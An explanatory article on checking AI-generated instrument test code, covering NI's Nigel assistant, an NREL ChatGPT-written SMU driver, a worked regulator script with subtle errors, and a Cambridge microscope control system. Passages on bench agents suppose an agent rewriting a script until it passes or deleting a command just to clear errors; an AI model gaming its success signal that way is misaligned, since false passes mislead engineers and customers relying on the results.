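# Human review and verification of AI-generated test and measurement code in engineering validation

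## Test and measurement code and how models write it

Engineering validation means showing through tests that a product meets its requirements in the conditions where it will be used. For example, a carmaker validates a brake controller before putting it in a car, and a chip company validates a power chip before shipping it in volume. Software runs most of the measurements. It sets up the instruments, applies signals to the product, reads values back and compares them with the values the requirements allow. Engineers used to write nearly all of this software. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write much of it, so engineers have to check code that no colleague wrote.

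### A test from requirement to report

For example, a carmaker might require the small computer that runs a car's door locks to draw no more than 100 microamperes in sleep mode, so that the battery can still start the engine after the car has been parked for a month. To test this, an engineer feeds the computer 12 volts through an ammeter, sends it the message that puts it to sleep, waits for it to shut down and reads a current of 42 microamperes. The computer is the device under test, or DUT, the usual name for whatever board, chip or control unit an engineer is measuring. The supply voltage and the sleep message are the stimulus.

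The limit is the value or range that separates a pass from a fail, in this case 100 microamperes. For a 5-volt output it would be a range, perhaps 4.9 to 5.1 volts. The reading of 42 microamperes is below the limit, so the verdict is a pass, and the test report gets a line with the unit's serial number, the reading, the limit and the verdict.

A test script is code that carries out these steps. Most bench instruments accept text commands in a common format called Standard Commands for Programmable Instruments (SCPI). To read the current, the script sends `MEAS:CURR:DC?` and the meter returns a number in amperes, here 0.000042. The rest of the script is ordinary code that sends a few more commands, waits, makes a comparison, and writes a line to a file. The whole script might be thirty lines long.

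The 100 comes from the test oracle, which is testers' term for whatever determines the correct result. For the lock computer, the oracle is the carmaker's written requirement. In other tests it is a reference model, such as a simulation of how fast a motor should spin up, or a calibrated standard, such as a resistor whose value a calibration laboratory has certified.

Some products need more elaborate test equipment than a meter and a power supply. A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) bench connects a real control unit to a simulated vehicle or machine in real time. For example, a brake controller receives wheel-speed signals from a simulated car skidding on ice, and the script checks whether the controller releases the brakes soon enough. Chip makers use automatic test equipment (ATE) to test chips in development and production. A power chip might sit in the machine's socket for two seconds while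 the code, called a test program, measures its outputs.

Engineers can also test a script without hardware by using a simulated instrument, which is software that responds to commands as the real instrument would. A simulated ammeter could return 0.000042 for every current query. This would show that the script sends a valid command and can read the reply, but not whether the lock computer goes to sleep.

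The last step is sign-off, in which a named person records their decision that test code or a test result may be used. The lead engineer on the lock computer might enter a name, a date and the script's version number in the test record before sending the results to the carmaker.

### Why an error in test code is different

Suppose the script reads the current one second after it sends the sleep message, although the unit takes ten seconds to shut down. The meter reads 40 milliamperes, four hundred times the limit, and the unit fails. This is a false fail, because the test rejects a DUT that meets its requirement. Somebody will investigate, because a failed unit holds up the project. They spend a morning repeating the measurement by hand, watching the current drop after ten seconds, and adding the missing wait to the script.

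Suppose the script's author forgot that the meter reports current in amperes and compared the reading with 100. A defective unit that never goes to sleep draws 40 milliamperes. The meter returns 0.04, which is less than 100, so the unit passes. Every other unit tested would pass too, since none could draw 100 amperes. A result that accepts a DUT that fails its requirement is a false pass. A loose wire would also produce one, even if the limit were correctly converted to amperes, because a unit without power draws no current and zero is under the limit.

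Engineers rarely investigate a test that passes. They ran it to find out whether the unit sleeps, and once the report shows a pass, they go on to the next requirement. A careful reader might notice the 0.04 in the column of readings, but a report can have thousands of lines, and people start with the failures, which are marked in red.

Tests, trial use and customers can each expose a fault in product code. Faults in test code often face no further check, because few teams write tests for their tests. People find and remove errors that cause false fails because these are annoying, but they have little reason to investigate a false pass. The errors left in a script after a year of use therefore tend to be the more dangerous kind, which cause false passes. All this was true when people wrote every line, but models increase the volume of code and reduce the chance to ask the author why a line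 is there.

### Scripts from a general chatbot

The simplest way to get a model to write test code is to ask a chatbot. An engineer describes the sleep-current test in a few sentences, names the meter and the limit, and receives a Python script. The engineer runs the script on the bench and pastes any error message back into the conversation, repeating until it runs without errors.

The model has only the engineer's prompt and what its training data contained about similar instruments. According to NI's *AI for Test & Measurement*, a comparison from a maker of test software, engineers who use general-purpose tools must add the hardware configuration, timing, synchronisation between instruments and error handling. They also "remain responsible for validating behavior, timing assumptions, driver usage, and coding standards". (A driver is the library through which code controls an instrument.)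 NI sells the alternative, so the comparison is hardly neutral, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. The lock computer's ten-second shutdown may be recorded in only one document on the carmaker's server. If nobody puts it into the prompt, the model has to guess how long to wait, and one second would look just as reasonable in the code.

### An assistant inside the test software: NI Nigel

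NI, formerly National Instruments, is now the test and measurement business of the industrial group Emerson. Its programs LabVIEW and TestStand both include Nigel, a language-model assistant. In LabVIEW, engineers write a program by drawing a diagram of function blocks and wires. The finished diagram is called a VI, short for virtual instrument. TestStand runs a sequence, which is NI's term for an ordered list of tests. It also applies the test limits and produces the report.

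Emerson's AI assistant, Nigel, moved from answering questions to writing code in under two years. A technical preview came out in late 2024, according to *From Prompt to Working Code* (Emerson Automation Experts, 2026), a company blog post. Emerson launched Nigel in July 2025 as an adviser that analysed code and recommended improvements (Emerson, 2025). An update in February 2026 added access to the local hardware and code completion, which suggested several possible next steps as the engineer worked. Prompt-based code generation followed in the third-quarter releases of LabVIEW and TestStand.

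In LabVIEW, the engineer types a request and the assistant, Nigel, produces a working diagram. According to Emerson Automation Experts, Nigel looks up relevant examples, uses the closest as a reference design, then takes individual functions from LabVIEW's palette and wires up their required inputs. In a demonstration, it took about two minutes to build a program that acquired data from an NI device and plotted the raw and smoothed signals on two graphs.

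The manual is more informative about what can go wrong. NI (2026) tells users to name the programming interface they want and attach any file the assistant should consider, because the coding agent cannot access even the VI the user has open. Users can then refine the result until it "matches your expected behavior", which assumes they have worked out beforehand what to expect. Each refinement creates a new VI and discards the earlier one, so an engineer who has checked the first version cannot rely on that check for the second. A request to move a graph could, in principle, produce a VI with a different measurement range.

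In TestStand, the engineer gives Nigel a CSV or Excel specification file with the tests, limits and conditions, and Nigel turns it into a sequence. For the measurement code, NI's TestStand manual says Nigel can either create stubs, which are empty modules for the engineer to fill in, or search a folder of existing modules and match them to the specification by file name, description, and input and output parameters.

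Stubs are fairly safe because an engineer can see that the measurement is missing. Matching deserves more suspicion because all three criteria describe a module only from the outside. A module named "sleep_current" that outputs a single current appears to meet the lock computer's requirement, even if somebody wrote it for an older unit that shut down in one second. Someone has to read the module's code to find out whether it measures the right thing at the right moment.

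#### The claim of half the time

Emerson (2026), the vendor, said in its release of 28 July 2026 that these features save up to 50% of the time and effort needed to develop and deploy test systems. It based this maximum on "internal benchmarking across representative engineering workflows", but did not list the workflows or report how many engineers took part or how long the same work took without Nigel.

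Emerson does not say whether the figure includes the time an engineer spends on review. "Develop and deploy" could include reading and trying out the generated code, or it could end when the code first runs. Suppose a sequence takes eight hours to write and two to check, and a model cuts the writing to four hours. The saving is 50% if only writing is counted. But if checking now takes five hours, because the reviewer did not write the code and has to work out what it does, the whole job takes nine hours instead of ten, a saving of 10%.

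Emerson's other figures do not help much. In May, Emerson (2026) wrote that its engineers had cut test development and troubleshooting "from days or hours to minutes" in internal testing. That would be a cut of far more than half, perhaps because it refers to single tasks and the July figure to whole systems. In an interview for Express Computer's *50% to 70% productivity gains*, Baskar Ceri, who runs NI's business in India, spoke of gains of 50% to 70%, but only "in some targeted areas". He added that this was "not a broad KPI", meaning not a measure the company tracks across its customers. The interview's one example is a maker of car horns with about 20 plants that used Nigel to find out-of-tolerance production batches in minutes, where the manual search had taken months. That example involves data analysis, so it is not evidence of how quickly anyone can write a test script they would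 trust.

Ceri told Express Computer that the early release's code generation was "way off" and that the new version is better.

#### What NI leaves to the engineer

NI is much more precise about responsibility than about time. Its *Securing Innovation*, a document on how Nigel handles customers' data, states that NI provides code suggestions as-is and that the end user is responsible for ensuring they are safe and suitable for the intended use. The code may have "performance, accuracy, or other issues", so the user should always test and review it, and should check the licences of any open-source parts. Under NI's separate terms for its generative AI tools, Emerson grants the user the rights to the output.

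Nigel makes a suggested change only after the user confirms it. Ceri says an engineer must accept, validate and verify the work before running it, even when an agent did it. Neither he nor the documentation specifies how to do this. A user can confirm a change after only glancing at the diagram, without tracing the wires.

NI also holds that Nigel is not a high-risk system under the European Union's AI Act, because it is an advisory tool that gives engineers information and code suggestions. That description fits the Nigel of 2025 better than the 2026 version, which Emerson's head of test and measurement now calls an "AI author". If Nigel only makes suggestions, the decision to use them still belongs entirely to the engineer, whatever the tool is called.

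### Whole test suites from requirements

Hyperpilot, a start-up that makes AI tools for safety-critical engineering, sells software that generates complete test suites from a set of requirements. A new integration exports these suites to the test automation software of dSPACE, a maker of HIL benches. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Hyperpilot, dSPACE Automate Testing for Safety-Critical Automotive Software* reports that the same tests can then run on simulated hardware, on a HIL bench and in a vehicle. The two companies are bringing in a limited number of carmakers and suppliers for pilot programmes.

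Hyperpilot is described as generating hundreds of tests per minute for a single unit of software, leaving engineers to review coverage, evaluate edge cases and approve the results. At 300 tests a minute, an engineer who spends one minute on each test needs five hours to review one minute of output. Nobody will keep this up for long, so either the reviewer checks only a sample or other software does part of the checking.

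### An agent at the bench

When a chatbot or Nigel writes test code, an engineer is still needed to get it onto the instrument. An agent, which is a language model that works in a loop with access to tools, runs the code itself. It writes a script, runs it on the instruments, reads the results, then revises and reruns the script until it reaches its goal. The engineer describes the desired outcome to the agent, rather than a script as with a chatbot. In an example from NI, an engineer provides the datasheet of a power management chip and asks for help testing the chip with whatever hardware is available.

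Nigel can start, stop, pause and resume test sequences, according to NI's TestStand manual, although NI says it controls nothing on the user's machine on its own. Published plans for Nigel include an agent that handles work from planning through debugging to managing test stations, and Ceri expects agent workflows to reach customers around the middle of 2027. Engineers can use a general coding agent and a Python library for SCPI commands to build their own agent that controls instruments, and research groups already use agents to write and run code on microscopes.

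The loop makes agents productive, but it is also a reason to worry about false passes. An agent needs some signal that it has finished. If that signal is a script that runs to the end without an error, the ampere mistake goes undetected. A pass is a worse signal, because the agent will keep changing the script until it gets one, which can result from either a good unit or a lax test.

Liquid Instruments, an Australian-founded maker of configurable instruments, designed its GenInst Studio around a stricter order of work. The tool generates the instrument itself, as logic for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. Brian Neff, an engineer at the company, told EEWorld that the engineer works with the tool to settle the specification and then the test conditions, and only then does the tool generate code. When an engineer requests a trigger that detects a certain drone radio, the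 tool prompts for the detection method, output, channel bandwidth and hold time, and drafts a test plan for the engineer to review. This order is a sensible defence against false passes, because the criteria are set before there is any code to fit them to. Neff's evidence for the process is his own experience, including a data buffer he had once built by hand. When he had the tool build it again, it found ways to test the buffer that he had missed.

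In EEWorld's *Putting hardware AI to the test, Part 3*, Neff also says that the company doesn't use the model once the instrument is running, because even a slight variation in levels or timing would spoil a measurement that must be repeatable. An agent that rewrites its script between runs breaks that rule by design. The natural compromise seems to be to let the agent work freely while the test is in development, then freeze the script before the first measurement that counts.

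### What a person still has to judge

Neff told EEWorld that his "hard line" is that AI should never have final authority over requirements, validation criteria, acceptance decisions or risk assessment. That authority is useful only if the person who holds it can check whether the code is correct, and with hundreds of tests arriving every minute, that person will need help from software.

Some of this help is easy to specify. A deterministic check always gives the same result for the same code. For example, a compiler rejects a misspelt function, and a short program can compare the pins in a test with the chip's pin list. Engineers can also use a seeded fault, a known error added deliberately to see whether a test or a reviewer finds it. For the lock computer, they could connect a 1-kilohm resistor across the 12-volt supply. It draws 12 milliamperes, a current that a correct script must fail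 but the script with the ampere mistake would pass. A team could have the resistor switched in automatically whenever a person or model changes the script.

Testing with a resistor cannot show whether 100 microamperes was the right limit, or whether a month in an airport car park was the right case to plan for. Most errors in test code fall somewhere between a misspelt function and a badly chosen limit. Safety standards also require evidence, called tool qualification, before engineers may rely on a tool's output without checking it. A team must decide which of these checks it may automate and what a person must still judge before signing.

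## A generated voltage test, checked line by line

Four materials scientists at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) had ChatGPT-4 write the control software for a common laboratory instrument. They published their prompts and corrections in *From text to test* (Fébba, Egbo and colleagues, 2024), a record that few people who get instrument code from a chatbot make public.

### ChatGPT-4 and a Keithley 2400

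The instrument was a Keithley 2400, a source-measure unit (SMU), which can supply a voltage while measuring current or supply a current while measuring voltage. The NREL team wanted it for current–voltage sweeps, in which the SMU steps the voltage across a device such as a diode and records the current at each step. Graduate students usually write the code for such sweeps while consulting a long manual.

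The researchers first asked ChatGPT whether it could write Python and was familiar with SCPI. They mistyped the acronym, which made no difference. ChatGPT suggested PyVISA, a Python library for communicating with instruments. They then asked for a Python class, a reusable block of code, to control the SMU, using standard terms such as "4-wire measurement mode" and "compliance level", the limit on current or voltage that protects the DUT. The first version ran without errors once they entered the instrument's address.

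The sweep was harder. ChatGPT's first attempt never switched on the SMU's output and didn't use functions ChatGPT had already written. After a few rounds of correction, the researchers pasted in a sweep example from the instrument's manual. ChatGPT copied it so closely that the new code could only supply current and measure voltage, and they had to ask for the other combinations. The program then timed out while the SMU was still measuring. When the researchers reported this, ChatGPT raised the waiting time to 25 seconds.

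The team made only two corrections by hand. The first was to how the sweep chose its measurement range. The second was to the number of points in a sweep, which is the distance from start to stop divided by the step size. The calculation needs an absolute value so that a downward sweep also gets a positive number. Early versions included it, but ChatGPT dropped it in a later rewrite. Without it, a sweep from 5 volts down to 0 in steps of 0.1 volts comes out at about minus 50 points. A sweep from 0 up to 5 still works, so testing only upward sweeps would not have revealed the error. The same risk exists whenever NI's Nigel refines a VI.

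ChatGPT also wrote a graphical interface, but the buttons for running a sweep and saving data stayed active when no instrument was connected. To reduce such omissions, the researchers made a template that lists the connection, the libraries and every function the code should have. The template helped, but ChatGPT still skipped some critical functions until the researchers asked it to compare its code with the list. The SMU software took a few hours to develop, but they still considered review by someone with programming experience important because "human review detected flaws that could otherwise go unnoticed".

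To test the finished module, Fébba and colleagues connected an experimental gallium-oxide diode, measured it at temperatures from 300 to 550 °C and fitted a standard diode equation to the results. The fits differed from the measured currents by 4.7% to 7.8% on average and implied an energy barrier of 1.1 electronvolts, similar to published values for related devices. This is decent evidence that the module's readings were not grossly wrong, but it could not reveal an error of one or two per cent. The article reports no reading of a known resistor or a calibrated voltage. The equation's adjustable terms for series resistance and voltage offset can also absorb errors from the wiring.

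This early work was still in review when OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models, and Fébba and colleagues already expected those models, along with longer context windows, to reduce omissions. Most of the faults they recorded were omissions: missing functions, placeholders, and lines lost in a rewrite. Newer models omit far less in a program this small, and an agent can deal with a timeout by itself. The engineer still has to supply the length of the test leads, as with the lock computer's shutdown time.

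### A regulator under load

The following example is constructed. It uses the same SMU, and the DUT is a voltage regulator, a chip that turns a 5-volt supply into a steady 3.300 volts. The requirement is that the output stays within 1%, between 3.267 and 3.333 volts, while the regulator delivers 1 ampere. The SMU can act as the load: with its current set to minus 1 ampere, it draws 1 ampere out of the regulator and measures the voltage at the same time. An engineer describes this to a model, switches on the regulator's supply and runs the script that comes back:

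```python
import pyvisa

smu = pyvisa.ResourceManager().open_resource("GPIB0::24::INSTR")
smu.write("*RST")                  # restore default settings
smu.write(":SOUR:FUNC CURR")
smu.write(":SOUR:CURR:RANG 1")
smu.write(":SOUR:CURR:LEV -1.0")   # draw 1 A from the regulator
smu.write(':SENS:FUNC "VOLT"')
smu.write(":SENS:VOLT:PROT 10")    # voltage ceiling
smu.write(":SENS:VOLT:RANG 20")
smu.write(":SENS:VOLT:RSEN ON")    # remote sensing
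smu.write(":FORM:ELEM VOLT")
smu.write(":OUTP:SMOD HIMP")       # disconnect when off
smu.write(":OUTP ON")
volts = float(smu.query(":READ?"))
smu.write(":OUTP OFF")
print(volts, "PASS" if 3.267 <= volts <= 3.333 else "FAIL")
```

The two lines that protect the hardware are correct, and an engineer should check them first. According to Keithley's *Series 2400 SourceMeter User's Manual* (2011), the voltage ceiling must be higher than any external voltage, or excessive current will flow into the SMU. Excessive current can also flow when the output turns off, unless the script has selected the high-impedance off state, which opens a relay.

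The script runs to the end and prints a believable voltage with a verdict. Four things are wrong with it.

### A command the instrument does not have

The line `:SENS:VOLT:RSEN ON` uses a command that the 2400 doesn't have, though the line is well formed and its comment describes what the engineer wants. Keithley's *Model 2461 Interactive SourceMeter Instrument Reference Manual* (2015) documents the command for a newer SMU, and a language model could easily carry it over to code for the 2400.

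Python raises no error, because `write` only sends text and does not wait for a reply. The 2400 discards the line, so the invented setting has no effect, and puts error −113, "Undefined header", into its error queue, which holds up to ten messages. The message appears briefly on the front panel and stays in the queue until a program requests it with `:SYST:ERR?`. An invented query would be easier to notice, because the script would wait for an answer and time out.

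The remedy is to send every setting through a short function that also reads the queue:

```python
def send(command):
    smu.write(command)
    error = smu.query(":SYST:ERR?")
    if int(error.split(",")[0]) != 0:
        raise RuntimeError(command + " -> " + error)
```

This deterministic check adds one exchange per command and detects the invented command on the first run. It might also have shortened the NREL conversation, because the 2400 has a separate error, +803, for operations not permitted with the output off. A simulated instrument would also detect the invented command if it rejected everything outside the 2400's command list, but not if it accepted any text and returned 3.300. An engineer reading the script without the manual would probably miss the invented command.

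The correct replacement is `:SYST:RSEN ON`. It has to come before `:OUTP ON`, because changing this setting switches the output off. Suppose instead that someone who only wants the error to disappear, or an agent whose goal is an empty error queue, makes the worse repair of deleting the line. The script then runs without errors.

### A reading taken too soon

The script switches the load on and reads the voltage immediately. A simple regulator that turns 5 volts into 3.3 at 1 ampere gives off 1.7 watts of heat, and its output can drift as the chip warms up. Suppose one unit delivers 3.325 volts at first and 3.336 volts once it is warm. Ignoring any error from the test leads, the script reads 3.325 volts and passes the unit, even though its output is outside the limits in normal use.

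The SMU has its own settling delay, which it sets automatically by default. On this range the automatic delay is 2 milliseconds, which is enough time for the SMU's source to settle but not for a warming chip to stabilize. Keithley also notes that the SMU skips the delay when the source stays on at a constant setting between triggered readings.

The engineer can expose the error by running the script five times in quick succession. The readings might climb from 3.325 to 3.328, 3.331, 3.333 and 3.334 volts, because each run leaves the chip a little warmer. The fifth run fails, and a steady climb of 9 millivolts is far too large to be noise. If the runs were an hour apart, the chip would cool down each time, and five readings of 3.325 volts would look like excellent repeatability.

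An engineer who knows that regulators warm up can find this error by reading the code, because the script goes straight from `:OUTP ON` to `:READ?`. The error queue stays empty, and a simulated instrument with a constant output voltage returns the same reading however soon the script takes it, so neither reveals the error. The script could keep reading until the voltage has stayed within a millivolt for several seconds before recording a value. A run with a much longer wait is a useful second check, since its result should match the others.

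### Forty millivolts in the leads

Now the deleted line matters. The SMU and the regulator are some distance apart, and the wires between them have resistance. Two metre-long test leads with their plugs might add up to 40 milliohms. At 1 ampere they drop 40 millivolts, so the voltage at the SMU's terminals is lower than the voltage at the regulator:

V(reading) = V(regulator) − current × lead resistance

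For a faulty unit at 3.340 volts, the calculation gives 3.340 − 1 × 0.040 = 3.300 volts. The script prints this seemingly perfect result and passes the unit.

Remote sensing, also called 4-wire measurement, avoids this with a second pair of wires. The first pair carries the 1 ampere. The second pair connects the SMU's voltmeter directly to the regulator's output and carries almost no current, so it has almost no voltage drop. Keithley recommends this arrangement for circuits below 1 kilohm and guarantees the stated accuracy only with it. The regulator under load is equivalent to 3.3 ohms, well below that threshold.

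The SMU starts in 2-wire mode, and `*RST` returns it to that mode. Keithley warns that "connections alone do not determine sense mode". An engineer may attach all four wires, check them carefully and see nothing wrong, while the SMU still measures in 2-wire mode because no line in the script selects 4-wire mode.

None of the checks so far detects the mistake. The error queue is empty because 2-wire measurement is a valid setting. Repeated runs agree because the lead resistance is the same each time. An engineer reading the script can find the mistake, but only by noticing that a line is missing.

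A simulated instrument can make the error even harder to notice. If someone sets its output to 3.340 volts, it returns 3.340 and the script correctly prints FAIL, although the same script gives the wrong verdict at the bench. The simulation has no leads, so the reading is the same with remote sensing on or off. To find the error, the simulation's author would have to add lead resistance and make the reading depend on the sense setting. Anyone who thought of that would probably have checked the script for the remote sensing command already. Simulation before hardware is good at finding other mistakes, such as commands in the wrong order.

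The NREL diode measurements also used 2-wire mode, with a current limit of 200 milliamperes. Keithley considers the error from lead resistance usually insignificant below 100 milliamperes if the leads have no more than 1 ohm. Above 100 milliamperes, whether the error is significant depends on the leads. Any lead resistance in the NREL measurements would have been included in the fitted series resistance without making the fit worse.

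### A unit that ought to fail

The reliable way to find the missing command is to run the script on a regulator that is known to be out of limits. The engineer loads an adjustable regulator with 1 ampere, trims it to 3.340 volts and confirms the value with a calibrated voltmeter whose own leads are directly on the output pins. The script should fail this unit, but it reads 3.300 volts and passes it, so the script is wrong, though the cause is still unknown. The difference of exactly 40 millivolts at 1 ampere then points to the leads.

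This is the same idea as the resistor across the lock computer's supply, but the faulty unit also has to be close to the limit and on the right side of it. The table shows the script's results for four regulators, first with 40-milliohm leads and then with shorter, 15-milliohm leads.

| Voltage at the regulator | Correct verdict | Script with 40 mΩ leads | Script with 15 mΩ leads |
|---|---|---|---|
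| 3.250 V | fail | 3.210 V, fail | 3.235 V, fail |
| 3.300 V | pass | 3.260 V, fail | 3.285 V, pass |
| 3.320 V | pass | 3.280 V, pass | 3.305 V, pass |
| 3.340 V | fail | 3.300 V, pass | 3.325 V, pass |

A known-bad unit at 3.250 volts doesn't expose the error, because the error pushes its reading further out of limits. A unit at 5 volts doesn't expose it either, because it would fail with or without remote sensing. A team that can't predict the direction of an error therefore needs two known-bad units, one just above the upper limit and one just below the lower limit.

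With the longer leads, a known-good unit at 3.300 volts also exposes the error, because the script rejects it. An engineer would notice this quickly when most of a batch failed. The shorter leads are more dangerous because the good units pass and the batch looks healthy, so only the unit at 3.340 volts reveals the error. This is a good reason to test the script with more than a known-good unit, which is the one most engineers have on hand.

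The known-good unit is still necessary, since a script that failed everything would give the right verdict on every faulty unit. It also guards against a bad fix. Someone who sees good units failing at 3.260 volts might lower the limits by 40 millivolts or add 40 millivolts to every reading, and either change works only until somebody replaces the leads. With one known-good and two known-bad units, the team can repeat the check after every change to the script or the wiring. The good unit should always pass, and the two bad units should always fail.

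The values of these reference units have to come from a separate calibrated meter. If the engineer had used the faulty script to trim the regulator to "3.340 volts", the actual output would have been 3.380 volts, and the script would have failed the unit as expected, without revealing its own fault. A test that takes its expected value from the DUT has much the same weakness.

### A reading of 3.331 volts

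With remote sensing on and a long enough wait before the measurement, a unit reads 3.331 volts. The upper limit is 3.333 volts, so the script passes the unit. Whether the unit should pass depends on how far the reading could be from the true voltage.

For a reading of 3.3 volts on the 20-volt range, Keithley specifies an accuracy of 0.015% of the reading plus 1.5 millivolts, or about 2 millivolts, after an hour's warm-up. Temperature, contacts and small variations in the load add to this. Suppose the engineer estimates the measurement uncertainty at 5 millivolts, which by the usual convention means that the true value is within 5 millivolts of the reading about 95% of the time. The regulator's true output is then probably between 3.326 and 3.336 volts. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is 2.5 millivolts and the limit is 0.8 standard deviations above the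 reading, so this unit has about a 21% chance of being out of limits.

Testing laboratories deal with this by means of a guard band, a margin between the limit in the requirement and the limit they apply to the reading. The international association of laboratory accreditation bodies sets out the choices in ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). A common choice is to make the guard band equal to the uncertainty:

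upper acceptance limit = 3.333 − 0.005 = 3.328 V

lower acceptance limit = 3.267 + 0.005 = 3.272 V

At a reading of exactly 3.328 volts, the risk of accepting a unit that is out of limits is below 2.5%. Without a guard band, the risk can reach 50% when the reading is exactly on the limit. If the guarded rule allows only pass and fail, the unit at 3.331 volts fails. ILAC also describes a rule with four outcomes, under which this unit would get a "conditional pass" and someone would have to decide what to do with it.

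The guard band shrinks the accepted range from 66 to 56 millivolts, so the test rejects some good units, such as one at 3.330 volts. The underlying guide, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), comes from JCGM, the joint committee that writes the reference documents on measurement. ILAC quotes its warning that a pass-or-fail rule that lowers the customer's risk always raises the producer's. A guard band also covers only the uncertainty that somebody has estimated. With remote sensing off, the 40-millivolt error is eight times the margin. Even with the shorter leads, the faulty unit reads 3.325 volts and passes the guarded limits.

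The limits in the script match the requirement, so they are not an error like the invented command, and a customer may agree to accept readings right up to the limit. Some standards already include the margin in their published limits, and adding a second guard band to those would reject good units for no benefit. Another rule in the ILAC guidance controls the average risk over many items. Applied to the regulator, it gives an upper limit of about 3.3326 volts, and the reading of 3.331 would pass. ILAC expects the laboratory and customer to agree on the rule before any measurement. The prompt contained no such agreement, and the generated script used the rule with no margin, probably without any sign that this was a choice.

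The error queue won't reveal this mistake, and neither will the known-bad regulator, since a unit at 3.340 volts fails under either pair of limits. An engineer has to compare the last line of the script with the rule agreed with the customer. After that, a simulated instrument is the best way to keep the limits correct. It can return 3.327 and 3.329 volts on demand, and the script must accept the first and reject the second. A real regulator suits this test poorly because its readings can vary by more than the 2 millivolts between those values.

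## A microscope control system tested in simulation first

Testing in simulation matters more when the real instrument is fragile. Physicists at the University of Cambridge had ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 write a whole control system for a scanning helium microscope, and they ran no scan code on the hardware until it had worked in a simulation. Their paper, *AI-designed and AI-implemented control systems for bespoke scientific instrumentation* (Wang, Ward and colleagues, 2026), describes how they checked the code and which kinds of errors they found.

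The microscope directs a fine beam of helium atoms at a sample and measures how many scatter in a particular direction. Small motors move and rotate the sample, and a picoammeter, a meter for very small currents, reads the detector. For each pixel, the control system moves the sample, waits and takes a reading. If the motors and the meter get out of sync, the microscope still produces an image, but with values in the wrong places.

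### Four layers of code

The researchers planned the system in conversation with the models, which they used through the ordinary web interfaces. They found ChatGPT better at the overall design and Claude better at the detailed code. The design has four layers:

- The hardware layer drives the motors and reads the picoammeter. The researchers supplied the manufacturers' code libraries and told the model to leave out synchronisation for now, because it tended to write functions that belonged to later stages.
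- The communication layer carries commands to the devices and publishes their readings, each with a timestamp, through a lightweight messaging system called MQTT.
- The scan control layer calculates the coordinates of every pixel, sends the moves, checks that the sample has arrived, and picks the matching value out of the stream of detector readings. It has to allow for the detector's lag.
- The user interface shows the settings, the live image and an emergency stop.

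Scan control took the most work. It contains most of the geometry and timing, and a small mistake there can cause a collision or distort an image.

### The order of the checks

New code first went through static checks, which examine code without running it, for syntax, imports and consistency between functions. The researchers then ran the code in the simulation, and a person read it for logic and safety. The code controlled the real microscope only after these steps, and under supervision.

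The second model also reviewed each module the first had written. The University of Cambridge news item *AI-Powered Code Compresses Microscope Software Development from Months to Weeks* (2026) places this review before the simulation, but in practice the steps formed a loop. When the models disagreed, a person chose the smallest change that fitted the rest of the system and passed the simulation. Many disagreements arose because the prompt lacked a constraint, so the researchers added it and had the model rewrite that part.

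Running the cheap checks first saves the reviewer's time, since nobody has to read code that does not run.

### A simulator with rules set by people

The simulated microscope uses a digital image as its sample and can add random noise. It receives the same commands as the real motors, moves the image at a set speed, and returns positions and brightness in the same format as the hardware. The control code therefore needs no changes to run on the real microscope.

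A model wrote the simulator too, so it might contain the same mistakes as the scan code. Suppose the beam meets the sample at 45 degrees. When the stage moves the sample back by 100 micrometres, the beam lands 100 micrometres to one side, so the scan code has to shift the sample sideways by the same amount to keep the beam on the same spot. If both the scan code and the simulator had the direction of this shift wrong, the errors would cancel and the simulated scan would look perfect, but on the real microscope the beam would land 200 micrometres from its target.

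Wang and colleagues therefore set the simulator's geometry themselves, defining the coordinate system, the centre of rotation, and how far a movement towards or away from the beam shifts the spot sideways. The model only turned these rules into code. Because a model can implement a correct rule incorrectly, the researchers also compared the simulator with their own calculations and with earlier experiments. Using what people already knew about the microscope as the test oracle is probably the part of the project most worth copying.

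### The loop that never ended

The researchers asked for a function that makes sure the stage has reached its target before the program takes a reading. The central lines of the model's answer, tidied into working Python, were:

```python
while current_position != target_position:
    pass
```

The loop does nothing until the two numbers are equal, while another part of the program updates the position. A real stage almost never reports exactly the number it was sent to, because its readings have noise and limited resolution. When the simulator added noise to the positions, the loop never ended and the scan stalled. The researchers asked for a tolerance, and the model wrote:

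```python
tolerance = 5e-9   # 5 nm
while abs(current_position - target_position) > tolerance:
    pass
```

The five-nanometre tolerance is 2% of the smallest pixel the team used, so it hardly affects the image. The simulation exposed the error in the first version only because somebody had thought to add noise to the positions.

This error was fairly harmless because a stopped scan is hard to miss. The corrected loop could fail less visibly, because it ends at the first reading within 5 nanometres, even if the stage is still moving and about to overshoot. As with the warming regulator, the safer rule is to wait until several readings in a row agree. The loop also has no time limit, so a jammed motor would cause the endless wait again unless another part of the program handles it.

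### Which check found which errors

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Static checks | Syntax errors, calls to functions that do not exist, additions nobody asked for |
| Second model | Errors by one model that showed up as different readings of the same prompt |
| Simulation, with a person judging the result | Most logic and arithmetic errors in scan control, including the endless loop |
| Human inspection | Inconsistencies in coordinates, timing and data handling, together with the simulation |
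| Supervised use on the microscope | No faults reported |

The simulation needed a person to judge it because a scan can run to the end and still draw the wrong picture.

Wang and colleagues write that errors were frequent in early versions of the scan code and that the workflow "effectively eliminated" them, but they give no error counts. Without counts, readers cannot tell whether the second model found anything the simulation would have missed, or whether a team short of time could drop one of the checks.

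They say that review by a second model cannot reliably find misaligned timestamps or faulty synchronisation between devices. Suppose the microscope spends one second on each pixel and the program pairs each position with a detector reading taken one second too late. Every pixel then gets its neighbour's brightness. If the microscope scans every row from left to right, the whole image shifts by one pixel and looks normal. If it reverses direction on alternate rows, neighbouring rows shift in opposite directions and a straight edge becomes jagged.

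The simulation is also unlikely to reveal this error, because a single program sends both the position and the brightness with no delay between them. A better test is to scan a sharp edge in both directions on the real microscope and check whether it appears in the same place.

### What the simulator left out

The simulator did not include hysteresis, which makes a stage stop in a slightly different place depending on the direction it came from. It also left out communication delays and thermal drift, the slow movement of parts as their temperature changes. Wang and colleagues say they built it only to check the logic under normal conditions.

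All three effects are well known, so somebody could add them to the simulation, but other faults are harder to anticipate. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, had language-model agents prepare the sharp metal tip of a different kind of microscope. While they were working, the motor that moves the tip to new areas jammed. The agent did not know this, guessed that the tip had left the crystal, and commanded longer moves. The operator then told it about the jam and raised the motor's voltage. The next 6,000 steps moved the tip by about 6.5 nanometres.

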